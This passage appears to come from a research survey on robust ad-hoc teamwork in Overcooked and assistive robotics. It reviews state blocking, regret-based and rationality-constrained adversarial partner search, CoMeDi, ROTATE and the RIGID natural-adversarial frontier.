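When a test changes the partner and the kitchen together, researchers can't tell which change caused a low score. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) therefore has a track with unfamiliar teammates in six familiar layouts. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) isolates team size instead. In its main test, robots work with unfamiliar teammates to chase evaders around random obstacles, and the team size changes. A second test keeps the unfamiliar teammates and random obstacles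 but fixes the numbers at three pursuers and two evaders.

### State blocking

Generating new kitchens requires control over the environment, which a designer may not have. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* proposes a way to get varied partners without changing the kitchen. During training, a partner loses points for entering a chosen state:

penalised reward = R(s, a, s′) − α if s′ is a blocked state, and R(s, a, s′) otherwise

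The partner can still enter the state, but it earns more by finding another way to do the task. For example, if it loses points for walking along the top of Coordination Ring, it may learn to carry onions round the other side. Penalizing different states can therefore produce partners that have different habits but still make soup. In practice, the penalty grows smoothly as the partner gets closer to the penalized state.

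Training involves two policies. The first takes the list of blocked states as an input and learns through self-play to maximise the penalised reward. The second is the agent, which learns to maximise the ordinary reward. The agent's partner is a copy of itself half the time and the policy that avoids blocked states the other half. The agent does not receive the list of states its partner is avoiding.

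Some states are bad choices for blocking. For example, an agent learns little from a partner that avoids picking up plates, because that partner can't serve soup. The method therefore estimates the value lost to each block, ΔV, and selects states with probability proportional to exp(−β × ΔV). Training starts with β = 0, so all states are equally likely, and ends with β = 1. If blocking a floor square lowers value by 0.5 points and blocking the plates lowers it by 3, the method selects the floor square about 12 times as often by the end of training.

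The clearest demonstration is a game in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each go to a different goal. There are 24 equally good ways to assign the agents to the goals. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. Fictitious co-play raised the cross-play score to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

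The gains in Overcooked were smaller but still large in some kitchens. The table gives cross-play scores with agents that the same method had produced in other training runs:

| Layout | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Varied kitchens | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
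| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 251 | 493 |

In Counter Circuit, removing the partners that avoid blocked states lowered the score from 168 to 38, so these partners account for most of the gain. Choosing blocked states uniformly instead of by ΔV gave 119, which supports using ΔV. The comparison with other methods somewhat favors this one, because the researchers tuned the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each layout.

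The column for varied kitchens conflicts with the results of Jha and colleagues, who found that varied kitchens gave better average cross-play than fictitious co-play in the five layouts. Here, fictitious co-play did better. The two teams trained the methods differently, and the published results don't show which difference was responsible.

The researchers also had 40 people play one-minute games with seven kinds of agent in all five layouts. Agents trained with state blocking scored highest in every layout, had the fewest collisions per soup served and received the best ratings for coordination. In one example from Counter Circuit, a person passes an ingredient over the counter. The self-play agent bumps into the person and continues on its own, while the state-blocking agent takes the ingredient and finishes the soup.

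Despite its name, the method mainly varies the partner's policy. It also exposes the agent to new states, because partners who take unusual routes leave the kitchen in unusual arrangements. It does not teach the agent about partners who have given up, since the training partners are still trying to serve soup. The agent encounters aimless behaviour only through random actions that the researchers mix into the partners' play.

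### Varying partners and kitchens together

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* varies both the partners and the environments used in training. The researchers first train a group of partners, each in self-play across many generated kitchens, and keep early, middle and late versions of each as partners of different skill. They then train a new agent with these partners across many kitchens, keeping the partners' policies fixed.

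Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety, but standard networks did not perform well. Planners had a similar problem in 2021, when too much variety seemed to make learning too hard. The 2026 agent has the additional task of predicting the next state from the game so far and its own action. Because the next state also depends on the partner's action, predicting it well requires some knowledge of the partner. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task.

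The researchers used a foraging game to vary partners and goal positions separately. The game has two goals, and two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same one and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals were in new positions. Agents trained in self-play with varied goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the partners and the positions were new, they earned about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners and positions.

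The foraging game result is better evidence for the distinction between states and partners than an average over Overcooked games, because each method failed where its training had lacked variety. It also limits an earlier result from Jha and colleagues' game with two green squares, where varied starting positions were nearly enough for success with new partners. In the foraging game, agents trained from varied starting positions still formed conventions that their new partners didn't share.

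In Overcooked, the combined method had the best average cross-play score in the five original kitchens, although it had never trained in them and most of its competitors had. It also outperformed training on varied kitchens alone in 100 further layouts, where the methods trained in one kitchen failed. Participants in the user study rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating agent. Its training partners scored 0.30 on a measure of how much their action choices differ, compared with 0.31 for the partners in fictitious co-play and 0.43 for those of a method designed to maximise diversity. The researchers nevertheless expect more varied partners and kitchens to improve the agent further.

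*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* creates partners during training instead of using a fixed group. It mixes the agent's own policy with biased random behaviour, and favours partners with whom the agent's results vary most. If the agent always succeeds or always fails with a partner, it has little to learn from another game. When a level generator is available, the method can choose the kitchen and the partner together. The method outperformed others with and without partner populations in Overcooked-AI and in Ruhdorfer and colleagues' challenge.

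Average scores don't show whether any of these agents would pass the 2021 tests, but *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* includes one analysis that comes close to a partner-with-memory test. In a scene from Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the top pot has two onions and the right-hand pot has one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the right-hand pot, which is closer, and leave the last onion to its partner. With a less trained partner, it tends to fill the top pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

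The scene is the same in both cases, so the agent must be using what it saw of the partner earlier in the game. The researchers found this dependence in all five kitchens, at a level far above chance. The partners were programs at different stages of training, so the analysis covers differences in skill but not a person who walks away from the keyboard.

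## Sabotage, competence and rationality in hostile partners

State blocking and the other methods of varying partners do not aim at any particular agent's weaknesses. A tester could instead hold the agent's policy π fixed and have a program search for the partner ρ with whom it earns the least:

minimise J(π, ρ) over all partners ρ

Such searches work well in competitive games because they find opponents who play to win, and the agent can learn from losing to them. In a shared task, as Knott and colleagues warned, the search soon finds a cook who stands in front of the serving counter for the whole game. The agent scores 0, but a perfect agent would too, so we learn nothing about the agent from the result. Researchers call this sabotage and have tried several ways to keep it out of the search.

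### Searching for the lowest score

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) demonstrates the problem of sabotage with STORM, a game in which two players collect red and green coins. When the players meet, the game draws one coin from each player's collection and rewards both players if the colours match. The researchers hid the players' positions from each other and trained a hostile partner for each of seven agents. Two agents had earned about 0.98 in training and two had earned nothing, but all seven scored 0 with their hostile partners because those partners had learned to collect no coins.

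Such partners are no better for training. One of the two agents that had earned nothing had trained with a partner that tried to lower its score, and no change in its own play could bring it a reward.

### Searching for the highest regret

Regret, the best response's score minus the agent's score with the same partner, seems to solve the problem. The best response to a cook who blocks the counter also scores 0, so the regret is 0 and the search moves on. But a search for high regret can still return very poor partners, as Wang and colleagues show with a one-step game:

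| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the agent plays A with probability p, its regret is 0 with a partner who plays X and 1 − p with one who plays Y. The search therefore favors the partner who plays Y, with whom every agent scores lowest. This partner does expose a mistake, because an agent that plays B should switch to A. The example shows only that regret does not limit how bad a partner the search may return.

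A partner can also create regret on purpose, by cooperating only with players who respond to a secret signal. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this a handshake. To get varied conventions, they trained each new pair of cooks to score highly together and poorly with cooks from earlier pairs. In their illustration, a cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A teammate from the same pair picks it up, and the two then make soup as usual. If the plate stays there, the cook treats the other player as a stranger and spoils the game.

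Suppose two cooks can score 200 points together but lose 5 by giving the signal. A handshake partner scores 195 with its best response and 0 with an agent that doesn't know the signal, for a regret of 195. An honest partner who circles the kitchen the other way might score 200 with its best response and 60 with the agent, for a regret of 140. The search would choose the handshake partner, although the agent could learn far more from the honest one.

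Sarkar and colleagues try to remove handshakes with mixed play. For a random number of steps, each action comes either from a game between teammates or from a game with a stranger. Teammates then play the rest of the game without being told of the switch, and training rewards the cooks for scoring well in that part. A cook who sees an untouched plate can no longer be sure that spoiling the game will be rewarded. The full method, CoMeDi, weights mixed play by β in the training objective.

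They tested different weights in a small game with five positions in a line. Two players move at the same time and do well if they land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large loss, so it is an easy way to sabotage. After one pair had learned a convention, a second pair had to find a different one:

| Weight on mixed play (β) | Second pair's own score (maximum 2) | Games with the first pair in which a player steps off | Games in which the second pair's convention matches the first |
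|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 24% |

The players sometimes sabotage if there is no mixed play, but they partly copy the convention they were supposed to avoid if there is too much. The right weight for mixed play depends on the game, and a designer who doesn't already know what sabotage looks like in that game may have trouble finding the right weight.

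In a study with 25 participants in Coordination Ring, an agent trained on CoMeDi's conventions scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 for one trained without mixed play and 2.08 for a self-play agent. Expert human partners averaged 3.25. The researchers classified 20 of the 25 participants as mostly following the first of the eight conventions, which came from ordinary self-play, so the added variety mattered most for the other five.

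### Requiring a competent partner

Wang and colleagues address the problem by requiring competence. A partner is competent if at least one policy can reach a set score, K, with them. The cook who blocks the counter fails this test for any K above 0. To enforce it during the search, the researchers add a second term to the regret:

[best response's score − agent's score] + λ × best response's score

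The weight λ sets how much the partner gains from being someone with whom a good player can succeed. Their first theorem says how large it must be. Let R_max be the highest score that any partner reaches with its best response, and R_min the lowest score that any partner reaches with the agent under test. If a partner maximises the objective, its score with its best response is at least

(λ × R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1),

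and this is no less than K whenever

λ ≥ (K − R_min) / (R_max − K).

If the best score is 100, the worst is 0 and the required score is 50, the weight must be at least 50/50 = 1.

To prove this, let a be the partner's score with its best response and b its score with the agent, so that the objective is (1 + λ)a − b. The search could choose the partner who reaches 100, for whom the objective is at least 100λ because regret is never negative. The objective must be at least as high for the partner it does choose, so (1 + λ)a − b ≥ 100λ. Since b is at least 0, a is at least 100λ/(1 + λ), which is 50 when λ = 1.

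The weight rises steeply with the required score. A score of 80 needs a weight of 4, and 90 needs a weight of 9. At λ = 9, one more point with the best response counts as much as ten points off the agent's score, so the search mostly finds skilled partners, whether or not the agent has trouble with them.

### Competence in the states the agent reaches

A handshake partner easily passes this test because it scores 195 with its best response. At λ = 1, the objective gives it 390 points and the honest partner who circles the other way only 340. The honest partner scores higher only when λ exceeds 11, or at no value of λ if signaling loses no points.

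The test starts every game from the usual first state, so it can miss a partner that cooks well in the situations its best response creates and gives up in all others. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a kitchen with a corridor one square wide. The robot cooks competently, but if anyone comes too close, it makes a safety stop for the rest of the game, which blocks the corridor and prevents anyone from finishing another dish. Its best response keeps its distance and never triggers the stop.

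They therefore measure competence and regret from all the states that come up in training, both in the partner's games with the agent and in its games with its best response:

2 × average regret over both groups of states
+ λ₁ × best response's score from states reached with the agent
+ λ₂ × best response's score from states reached with the best response

To estimate these terms, the algorithm switches players mid-game. In some games, the partner starts with the agent, and the best response replaces the agent at a random step. Only the score after the switch counts, so a partner that sabotages the game before then lowers its own score. In other games, the agent replaces the best response, so a completed signal no longer guarantees that the partner is still playing with the best response.

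A second theorem guarantees competence under this objective. If the best and worst averages over the relevant states are again 100 and 0, weights that add up to 2 guarantee an average of 50. This applies only to the average over visited states, so a partner could still ruin a state that rarely comes up.

The full method, ROTATE, alternates between training a new partner against the current agent and training the agent with partners drawn at random from all those found so far. Wang and colleagues avoid concentrating on the hardest partners because some conventions conflict and no agent can do well with every partner.

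### The sabotage game

A small game shows what the additional requirement achieves. Two players choose among three actions for up to five rounds, and both see all earlier choices. Two of the actions, H and T, allow them to cooperate in different ways. If either player chooses the third, S (sabotage), both lose a point and the game ends. A round without sabotage can go four ways, so the players can face 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 different situations.

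When Wang and colleagues trained partners to maximise regret from the start of the game, the last partner was almost certain to choose S in more than a third of the 341 situations, whereas ROTATE's last partner almost never chose S in any of them.

The competence term alone does not explain the difference. When competence was required only from the start of the game, the average sabotage probability was still 0.21 at a weight of 5. When the researchers measured regret and competence from all visited states, the probability fell to zero with a weight of 3 on the states reached with the agent, but was still 0.08 with a weight of 5 on the states reached with the best response. This fits the robot chef example, in which the trouble occurs only in states that the best response avoids.

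### ROTATE in the kitchens

Wang and colleagues ran a larger test in the five original kitchens and a foraging game in which two players collect apples. Each task had 9 to 13 test partners. Some had learned by self-play, others came from a method for producing diverse partners, and the rest were programmed by hand. The table gives the average score in the kitchens and the percentage of apples collected in foraging. The last column shows results for agents trained against partners that minimise the score.

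| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious co-play | Score-minimising partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5% | 85.8% | 77.9% | 19.0% |
| Cramped Room | 175 | 145 | 129 | 108 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 252 | 168 | 182 | 259 |
| Counter Circuit | 83 | 72 | 72 | 65 |
| Coordination Ring | 116 | 112 | 78 | 78 |
| Forced Coordination | 107 | 104 | 83 | 36 |

ROTATE had the highest average in five of the six tasks. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, the kitchen where each cook can make soup alone. An agent trained with saboteurs learns to do everything itself, which works well there and very badly in Forced Coordination.

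ROTATE also did best in the same five tasks when the researchers counted only each agent's score with its worst test partner. In the kitchens, though, its scores with those partners were 34% to 56% of what a best response could achieve. With clones of recorded human players, ROTATE matched or beat the strongest competitor in every kitchen. CoMeDi scored about the same as ROTATE in four kitchens but much lower in Asymmetric Advantages.

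The case for checking every visited state is weaker in these tasks than in the sabotage game. Requiring competence only from the start of the game closed part of the gap to ROTATE in four of the six tasks, and Wang and colleagues accept that it was enough to reduce sabotage there. More cooperative partners also did not always train a better agent. In Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, intermediate competence weights gave the best results with unfamiliar partners. The theorems guarantee a certain quality of partner but don't prove that an agent learns more from such partners.

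The theorems also assume that the search finds the exact maximum, but a neural network may not find it. In the foraging game, 2 of the 30 generated partners did nothing. In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimated regret stayed negative after the eighth round of training. True regret can't be negative, so the supposed best response must have done worse than the agent. When the researchers trained new best responses for five partners in Counter Circuit, the scores differed from the original estimates by up to 29 points, more than the value of one soup.

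The researchers tested for handshakes by replacing a growing share of the best response's actions with random ones. If partners relied on handshakes, a missed signal should make the score collapse. In Counter Circuit the score fell gradually, from 141 points with no random actions to 102 when half were random and 16 when all were. But these figures are averages over all the partners, so sudden drops at different points for different partners could still produce a smooth decline. Recordings of typical games offer some separate reassurance, since they show recognisable ways to share the work, such as passing onions over the counter, and no blocking or hoarding.

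### Requiring a rational partner

Lauffer and colleagues restrict the search in another way. They require the partner to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the other player might follow:

minimise J(π, ρ) over partners ρ, provided that ρ is a best response to some policy π′

The policy π′ need not be the agent's own. A partner may be rational because it suits a different player, and it may do very badly with the agent under test. In their example, both players receive the number in the table:

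| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted search always returns a partner who plays E. The agent gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. But E is never a best response, because C or D would always earn more. If the agent always plays A, the restricted search returns a partner who plays D, which is the best response to an agent that plays B. The agent scores 0 and can improve by playing B more often.

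If the agent plays A with probability p, its expected reward is p with a partner who plays C and 1 − p with one who plays D. The lower of the two is highest at p = 0.5, so the agent plays A half the time, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 with any rational partner. As in the fire task, choosing at random loses 0.5, since two players who had agreed on a convention would get 1.

Checking directly whether a policy is a best response to anything would be hopeless in a large game. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add a third policy, the manipulator, which serves as the hostile partner's training companion. Each round of training has four steps:

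1. A copy of the hostile partner practises with the manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a higher score.
2. The updated copy plays with the agent under test.
3. The algorithm adjusts the manipulator so that practising with it would have left the agent with a lower score.
4. The real hostile partner takes a learning step with the manipulator.

The hostile partner only tries to score well. The manipulator can do harm only by choosing what kind of player the partner adapts to. In the small game, a manipulator that always plays B teaches the partner to play D, so an agent that always plays A scores 0 with that partner. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

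### The agent that could only go clockwise

In Cramped Room, a self-play agent scored 240 points with itself but only 4.6, or about one soup in every four games, with the partner that the search found. The agent expected both cooks to move round each other clockwise, but the partner went anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. The partner wasn't blocking anything on purpose.

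This result is useful to a tester because the partner's behaviour is reasonable and a more flexible agent could cope with it. Ordinary cross-play can miss such a failure. The ten self-play agents in *OvercookedV2* scored almost as well with one another in this kitchen as with themselves, but if all ten had settled on the same direction, none of their games would have tested the other direction.

The search can also miss weaknesses. In STORM with hidden positions, Lauffer and colleagues tried two restricted searches, one for the lowest score and one for the highest regret:

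| How the agent had trained | Unrestricted search | Rational partner, lowest score | Rational partner, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against rational partners who lower its score | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against rational partners who raise its regret | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play agent looked almost perfect in the search for the lowest score, but the search for regret found a partner with whom it scored 0.16. If both partners were rational, the first search missed the minimum by a wide margin. A high score from such a search is therefore poor evidence that an agent has no weaknesses, although a low score is good evidence that it has one. Training against rational partners made agents more robust to the two searches combined.

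Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their training produces truly rational partners. The manipulator's updates are also noisy and need large amounts of data. In one application, adding manipulators made training about three times slower.

The definition of rationality can also fail to exclude any policy. In Forced Coordination, if the left-hand cook never passes anything over the counter, the right-hand cook scores 0 whatever they do. Every policy for the right-hand cook, including refusing to cook for anyone, is then a best response to that left-hand cook. The training method is stricter, because a partner who gets 0 for every action has no incentive to learn sabotage, and about a tenth of the training weight in the kitchens goes to games with the actual agent, in which the partner also tries to score.

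### Two definitions of sabotage

The two remedies rest on different definitions of sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues define it as irrational behaviour, produced by a training objective, in which players act against their own interest in the underlying game. Wang and colleagues apply the word to the objective itself, which encourages sabotage if a partner can do better on it by becoming incompetent in states that the partner reaches with the agent. In their view, the robot chef's stop is not sabotage if the robot learned it for safety, but it is the product of sabotage if the robot learned it to raise the agent's regret.

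Neither requirement implies the other. The robot chef can be rational, provided that it cooks as well as possible with someone who keeps clear. But it isn't competent in every state, because nobody can cook with it after it stops. Another small game from Lauffer and colleagues gives the opposite case:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
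| Agent plays B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

C earns more than D whatever the agent does, so a partner who plays D is irrational. But an agent that plays A scores 0.9 with this partner, so the partner is competent if the required score is 0.9 or less. The game has only one state, so checking more states would change nothing.

| Partner | Competent in every visited state? | Rational from the start of the game? |
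|---|---|---|
| Robot chef that stops for good when crowded | No | Yes |
| Partner who always plays D | Yes, at a required score of 0.9 | No |

Which requirement is better depends on the partners an agent will meet. Like the partner who plays D, people often play a little worse than they could, no matter who they play with, and a strict rationality requirement would exclude them from the search. A competence requirement allows them, but it also allows partners who give up a tenth of a point to hurt a stranger. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* avoids the choice by never rewarding a partner for lowering the agent's score, but as a result it doesn't seek out a given agent's weaknesses.

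### Conflicting results for CoMeDi

The two teams report very different experiences with CoMeDi. Wang and colleagues found it one of the strongest competitors to ROTATE, and second-best in Cramped Room. Lauffer and colleagues found that its partners sabotaged each other in that same kitchen. They trained pairs of policies to score well with themselves and poorly with each other, by three methods:

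| Method | Score with itself | Score with the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection against sabotage | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Rationality constraint | 240 | 240 |

Recordings showed cooks standing in front of the plate dispenser to stop the other from finishing a dish, although the score of 2 alone might suggest that CoMeDi had found two incompatible conventions. In a version of STORM where both players lose points whenever either stands on a certain square, CoMeDi's policies also learned to take large losses on purpose when paired with strangers.

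Lauffer and colleagues explain the failure with games like the one in which D is always worse than C. Mixed play works by hiding from a player whether it is with a teammate or a stranger, but a partner who plays D doesn't need to know. Playing D loses it a tenth of a point with a teammate who plays A and makes a stranger who plays B lose a whole point, so the objective can favour D even when all games look the same.

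The results conflict less than they appear to, because the teams measured different things. Lauffer and colleagues scored the generated policies with each other, while Wang and colleagues scored an agent that had trained with such policies. CoMeDi's first convention comes from ordinary self-play, so an agent that trains with the whole set still has at least one cooperative partner. The weight on mixed play may also matter, as it did in the game with five positions. When Wang and colleagues replaced ROTATE's own objective with a version of mixed play, scores fell in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Mixed play seems to reduce sabotage without reliably preventing it, and an agent's good results don't prove that its training partners were acting in good faith.

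### How much coordination the kitchens require

With the rationality constraint, the two policies in Cramped Room were fully compatible, scoring 240 points each way. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little room for different conventions, and that good policies score badly together there only if something rewards them for sabotage. The failure of the agent that could only go clockwise is consistent with this, because the kitchen allows an agent to adapt to either direction and that agent was too inflexible to do so.

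Some researchers extend the criticism to the whole game. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, calculate how much an agent must know about its partner in order to play optimally. They put two partner policies in the same class if exactly the same policies are best responses to both. The agent then needs to know only its partner's class, and if there is just one class, it needs to know nothing. The calculation is exact, so they applied it to very short tasks:

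| Task | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| Put a tomato in the pot and an onion exactly one step later | 2 |
| The same, with the pot hiding the cooks from each other | 6 |
| Share a kitchen with one useful central square | 2 |
| Put an onion and a tomato in one pot in Coordination Ring | 1 |

The result for Coordination Ring is surprising, given that the cooks can choose different vegetables, pots and directions. It arises because each cook can see what the other is doing and respond in time. Knowledge of the partner matters only when both must choose between incompatible plans at the same moment, and Lauffer and colleagues argue that such moments are rare in Overcooked. When the cooks can't see each other, they have to agree in advance on who fetches what and on one of three possible moments for the tomato, which gives the six classes.

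This calculation uses a Coordination Ring task that lasts only 11 steps, compared with 400 in a standard game. It also considers only partners who respond optimally in every situation, which excludes people who stubbornly keep going anticlockwise. Such people are a large part of what a tester wants to know about.

*OvercookedV2* reaches a similar conclusion from its experiments with extra starting states, and calls the original game unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. The results for Forced Coordination support this conclusion best. The remaining gaps in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit suggest that those kitchens may still require some coordination.

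For a tester, an agent that freezes in an unfamiliar state has failed whether or not the task required coordination. Whether it did matters more for explaining the failure. In a kitchen with little room for conflicting conventions, a very low score between two capable players suggests sabotage or brittleness, and recordings of the games can help tell them apart.

The new kitchens in *OvercookedV2* make real clashes of convention more likely. In one, only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can press a button to show it to the other, which costs points, or invent a free signal, such as putting a certain ingredient on the counter. Wrong dishes lose points. The researchers compared four training methods there, including other-play, which shuffles the ingredients during training so that agents can't rely on arbitrary signals:

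| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Self-play with extra starting states | 156 | −17 |
| Other-play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 |

No method did well on both measures. The self-play agents used private signals that new partners misread, and more practice in unfamiliar states helped only a little. A hostile search in this kitchen would rely less on sabotage to produce a low score, because a competent and rational partner could cause one just by using a different signal.

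## Searching for failures among human-like partners

A partner can be competent and rational and still behave in ways that no person would. A search that requires only competence and rationality may therefore turn up failures that would never happen in use. To avoid this, the search also needs to test whether a partner's behaviour is plausible for a person.

Researchers have tried three kinds of test for whether a simulated partner is human-like. One scores behaviour by its resemblance to recorded motion. Another accepts any behaviour that a program trained on cooperative play can generate. In the third, a designer sets limits on the person's inputs and maps the failures that occur within them. Any of these tests can accept unrealistic partners or exclude real people. The second error is easier to overlook because the excluded people never appear in the results. A useful check is whether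 the test includes a person with a hand tremor, whose movements are unusual but real, and who may need an assistive robot more than most people.

### Trading low reward against human-like motion

In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) study robots that physically help people. They argue that a robot may fail when an adversary makes a tiny change to a person's movements, yet cope with much larger changes of the kind people make. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the robot will fail.

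Their search starts with an original human policy, π⁽ᴴ⁾, and a robot policy π trained to assist it. It then looks for a new human policy ρ with whom the robot does badly:

minimise J(π, ρ), provided that D(ρ, π⁽ᴴ⁾) ≤ δ

D measures how far the new policy departs from the original and is 0 if they behave identically. Nobody knows the right value for δ, so He and colleagues move the limit into the objective and try many weights:

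maximise −J(π, ρ) − λ × D(ρ, π⁽ᴴ⁾)

At λ = 0 the partner is purely hostile. At very large λ it behaves like the original person.

To illustrate this exchange with the fire task, suppose the person takes the extinguisher with probability 0.9 and the AI always takes the hydrant, so they succeed 90% of the time. For D, He and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, which sums (new probability − old probability)² / old probability over all actions. If the new partner takes the extinguisher with probability q, the success rate is q and the divergence is (q − 0.9)² / 0.09. The optimal q for the search is then 0.9 − 0.045/λ, or 0 if that value is negative.

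| λ | Partner takes extinguisher (q) | Success rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.9 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 60% | 1 |
| 0.05 or less | 0 | 0% | 9 |

Each row shows the most harmful partner at that distance from the original person, and together these partners form a frontier. The last row gives little information about this person, who rarely takes the hydrant, but the middle rows show how quickly the AI's success falls as the person becomes less predictable.

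In any one-step task, the largest possible drop in reward is the standard deviation of the reward with the original person times the square root of the divergence, as long as no probability reaches zero. Here the standard deviation is 0.3, so a divergence of 1 can lower the reward by up to 0.3. An AI that tosses a coin succeeds half the time whatever the person does, so its frontier is flat. It is perfectly robust in this sense, but it does worse than the other AI with the original person.

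### Plotting the frontier

Because nobody can write out the probability of every arm movement, He and colleagues train a discriminator, a neural network that learns to output −1 for the original person's motion and +1 for the hostile partner's. The partner and the discriminator take turns training, so the partner has to find harmful motion that the discriminator can't easily tell from the original person's.

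A partner's naturalness is the share of its motion that the discriminator attributes to the original person. Its adversarialness is the negative of the robot's reward, rescaled from 0 to 1. The method, called RIGID, plots every partner it finds by these two values and connects the outermost points to form the natural-adversarial frontier.

A small change in λ can make the partner switch to a completely different motion. RIGID therefore finds the largest jump in naturalness between neighboring values of λ tried so far and tests more values between them. Computing one frontier took 54 training runs and 648 hours of processor-core time.

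The area under the frontier summarises the curve in one number, and a lower area usually means a more robust robot. But the area weights failures equally, whether the partner's motion is very human or bizarre. Suppose one robot has an adversarialness of 0.4 at every level of naturalness, while another has an adversarialness of 1 below a naturalness of 0.4 and 0 above it. Both have an area of 0.4, but most designers would prefer the second robot because it fails only with strange partners. He and colleagues describe a sharp drop as the ideal shape and advise looking at the whole curve.

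### The itch-scratching experiment

In the experiment, a simulated person sits in a chair that has a robot arm mounted on it. The person has an itch on the forearm or the upper arm, and only the person knows which. Both players earn reward when the robot scratches the right place and lose reward when it touches the body elsewhere. The robot succeeds if it makes meaningful contact for 25 time steps.

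He and colleagues defined natural motion using recordings of a simulated person rather than real people. They trained the simulated person and a robot together, then kept the simulated person and trained a new robot to assist that person. The new robot succeeded nearly every time. They used forty recordings of the pair, ten minutes in all, as the standard for naturalness. RIGID found many partners with a naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8 who made the robot fail.

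To compare these partners with people, the researchers recruited eight novices who had never used the robot in virtual reality. The novices learned about the task and watched successful examples before the robot assisted them. One of the researchers then acted as an expert adversary and tried to provoke collisions with the robot. For both robots tested, all the novices' and the expert's behaviour fell below the frontier, so RIGID had found partners who were at least as natural and did more harm. The expert found the robot with the larger area under its frontier easier to defeat, because extending an arm sent that robot into an unstable spin.

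He and colleagues take this as evidence that the frontier is exhaustive, meaning that it encloses every failure a person could produce, but nine people are too few to show that. The agreement about which robot was weaker is also slight evidence, since ranking two robots at random would be correct half the time.

Another 15 novices evaluated the naturalness score. They watched the original pair, then said whether a motion from RIGID or a user's motion with a similar score was closer to the original. They saw no large difference, which supports the score as a measure of resemblance. However, the original motion came from a simulated person, so the judges did not test whether real people would move that way.

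The researchers then compared four ways of training the robot:

| Training | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| With three different simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns to represent varied human behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Ordinary training, then practice on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100% |

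The text accompanying these results says that existing methods improve on ordinary training. Training with three simulated people did, but PALM had a worse area than the baseline (0.668 against 0.630) and succeeded less often. Both differences in area are hard to interpret because the search is partly random and the table gives no margin of error.

Training on the failures RIGID found produced a much larger improvement. The researchers picked the most harmful partners with a naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and used them in 15% of further training. Because the final evaluation also used RIGID, the gain may partly reflect practice for this kind of test. Failures found by the human expert would have provided a more independent test.

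### Why a real person can count as unnatural

Suppose 2% of the people in a set of recordings have a tremor, and a hostile partner always moves as they do. This motion is 50 times as common in the partner's games as in the recordings, so a well-trained discriminator will attribute it to the hostile partner, even though every movement is one that a real person makes. The chi-squared divergence is 1/0.02 − 1 = 49, compared with 9 for a partner in the fire task who never takes the extinguisher.

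The score therefore measures how well a partner represents the recorded group as a whole. A partner that behaves like the same rare person in every game is penalised. If a robot injures people with tremors, this failure would appear at the unnatural end of RIGID's plot, where a designer may feel entitled to ignore it.

The exclusion is even stricter in the itch-scratching experiment, because the recordings contain only one simulated person, who has no tremor. The discriminator also has no memory, so it may miss irregularities that appear only over time. A tester could avoid the exclusion by recording people with tremors separately, training a discriminator on those recordings alone, and plotting a frontier for that group.

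### Later models of human movement

The same trade-off appears in tests of self-driving cars. The 2024 paper *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* trains a nearby driver to endanger the car under test, for example by braking hard or changing lanes suddenly. The driver also earns reward for driving similarly to a model learned from human driving.

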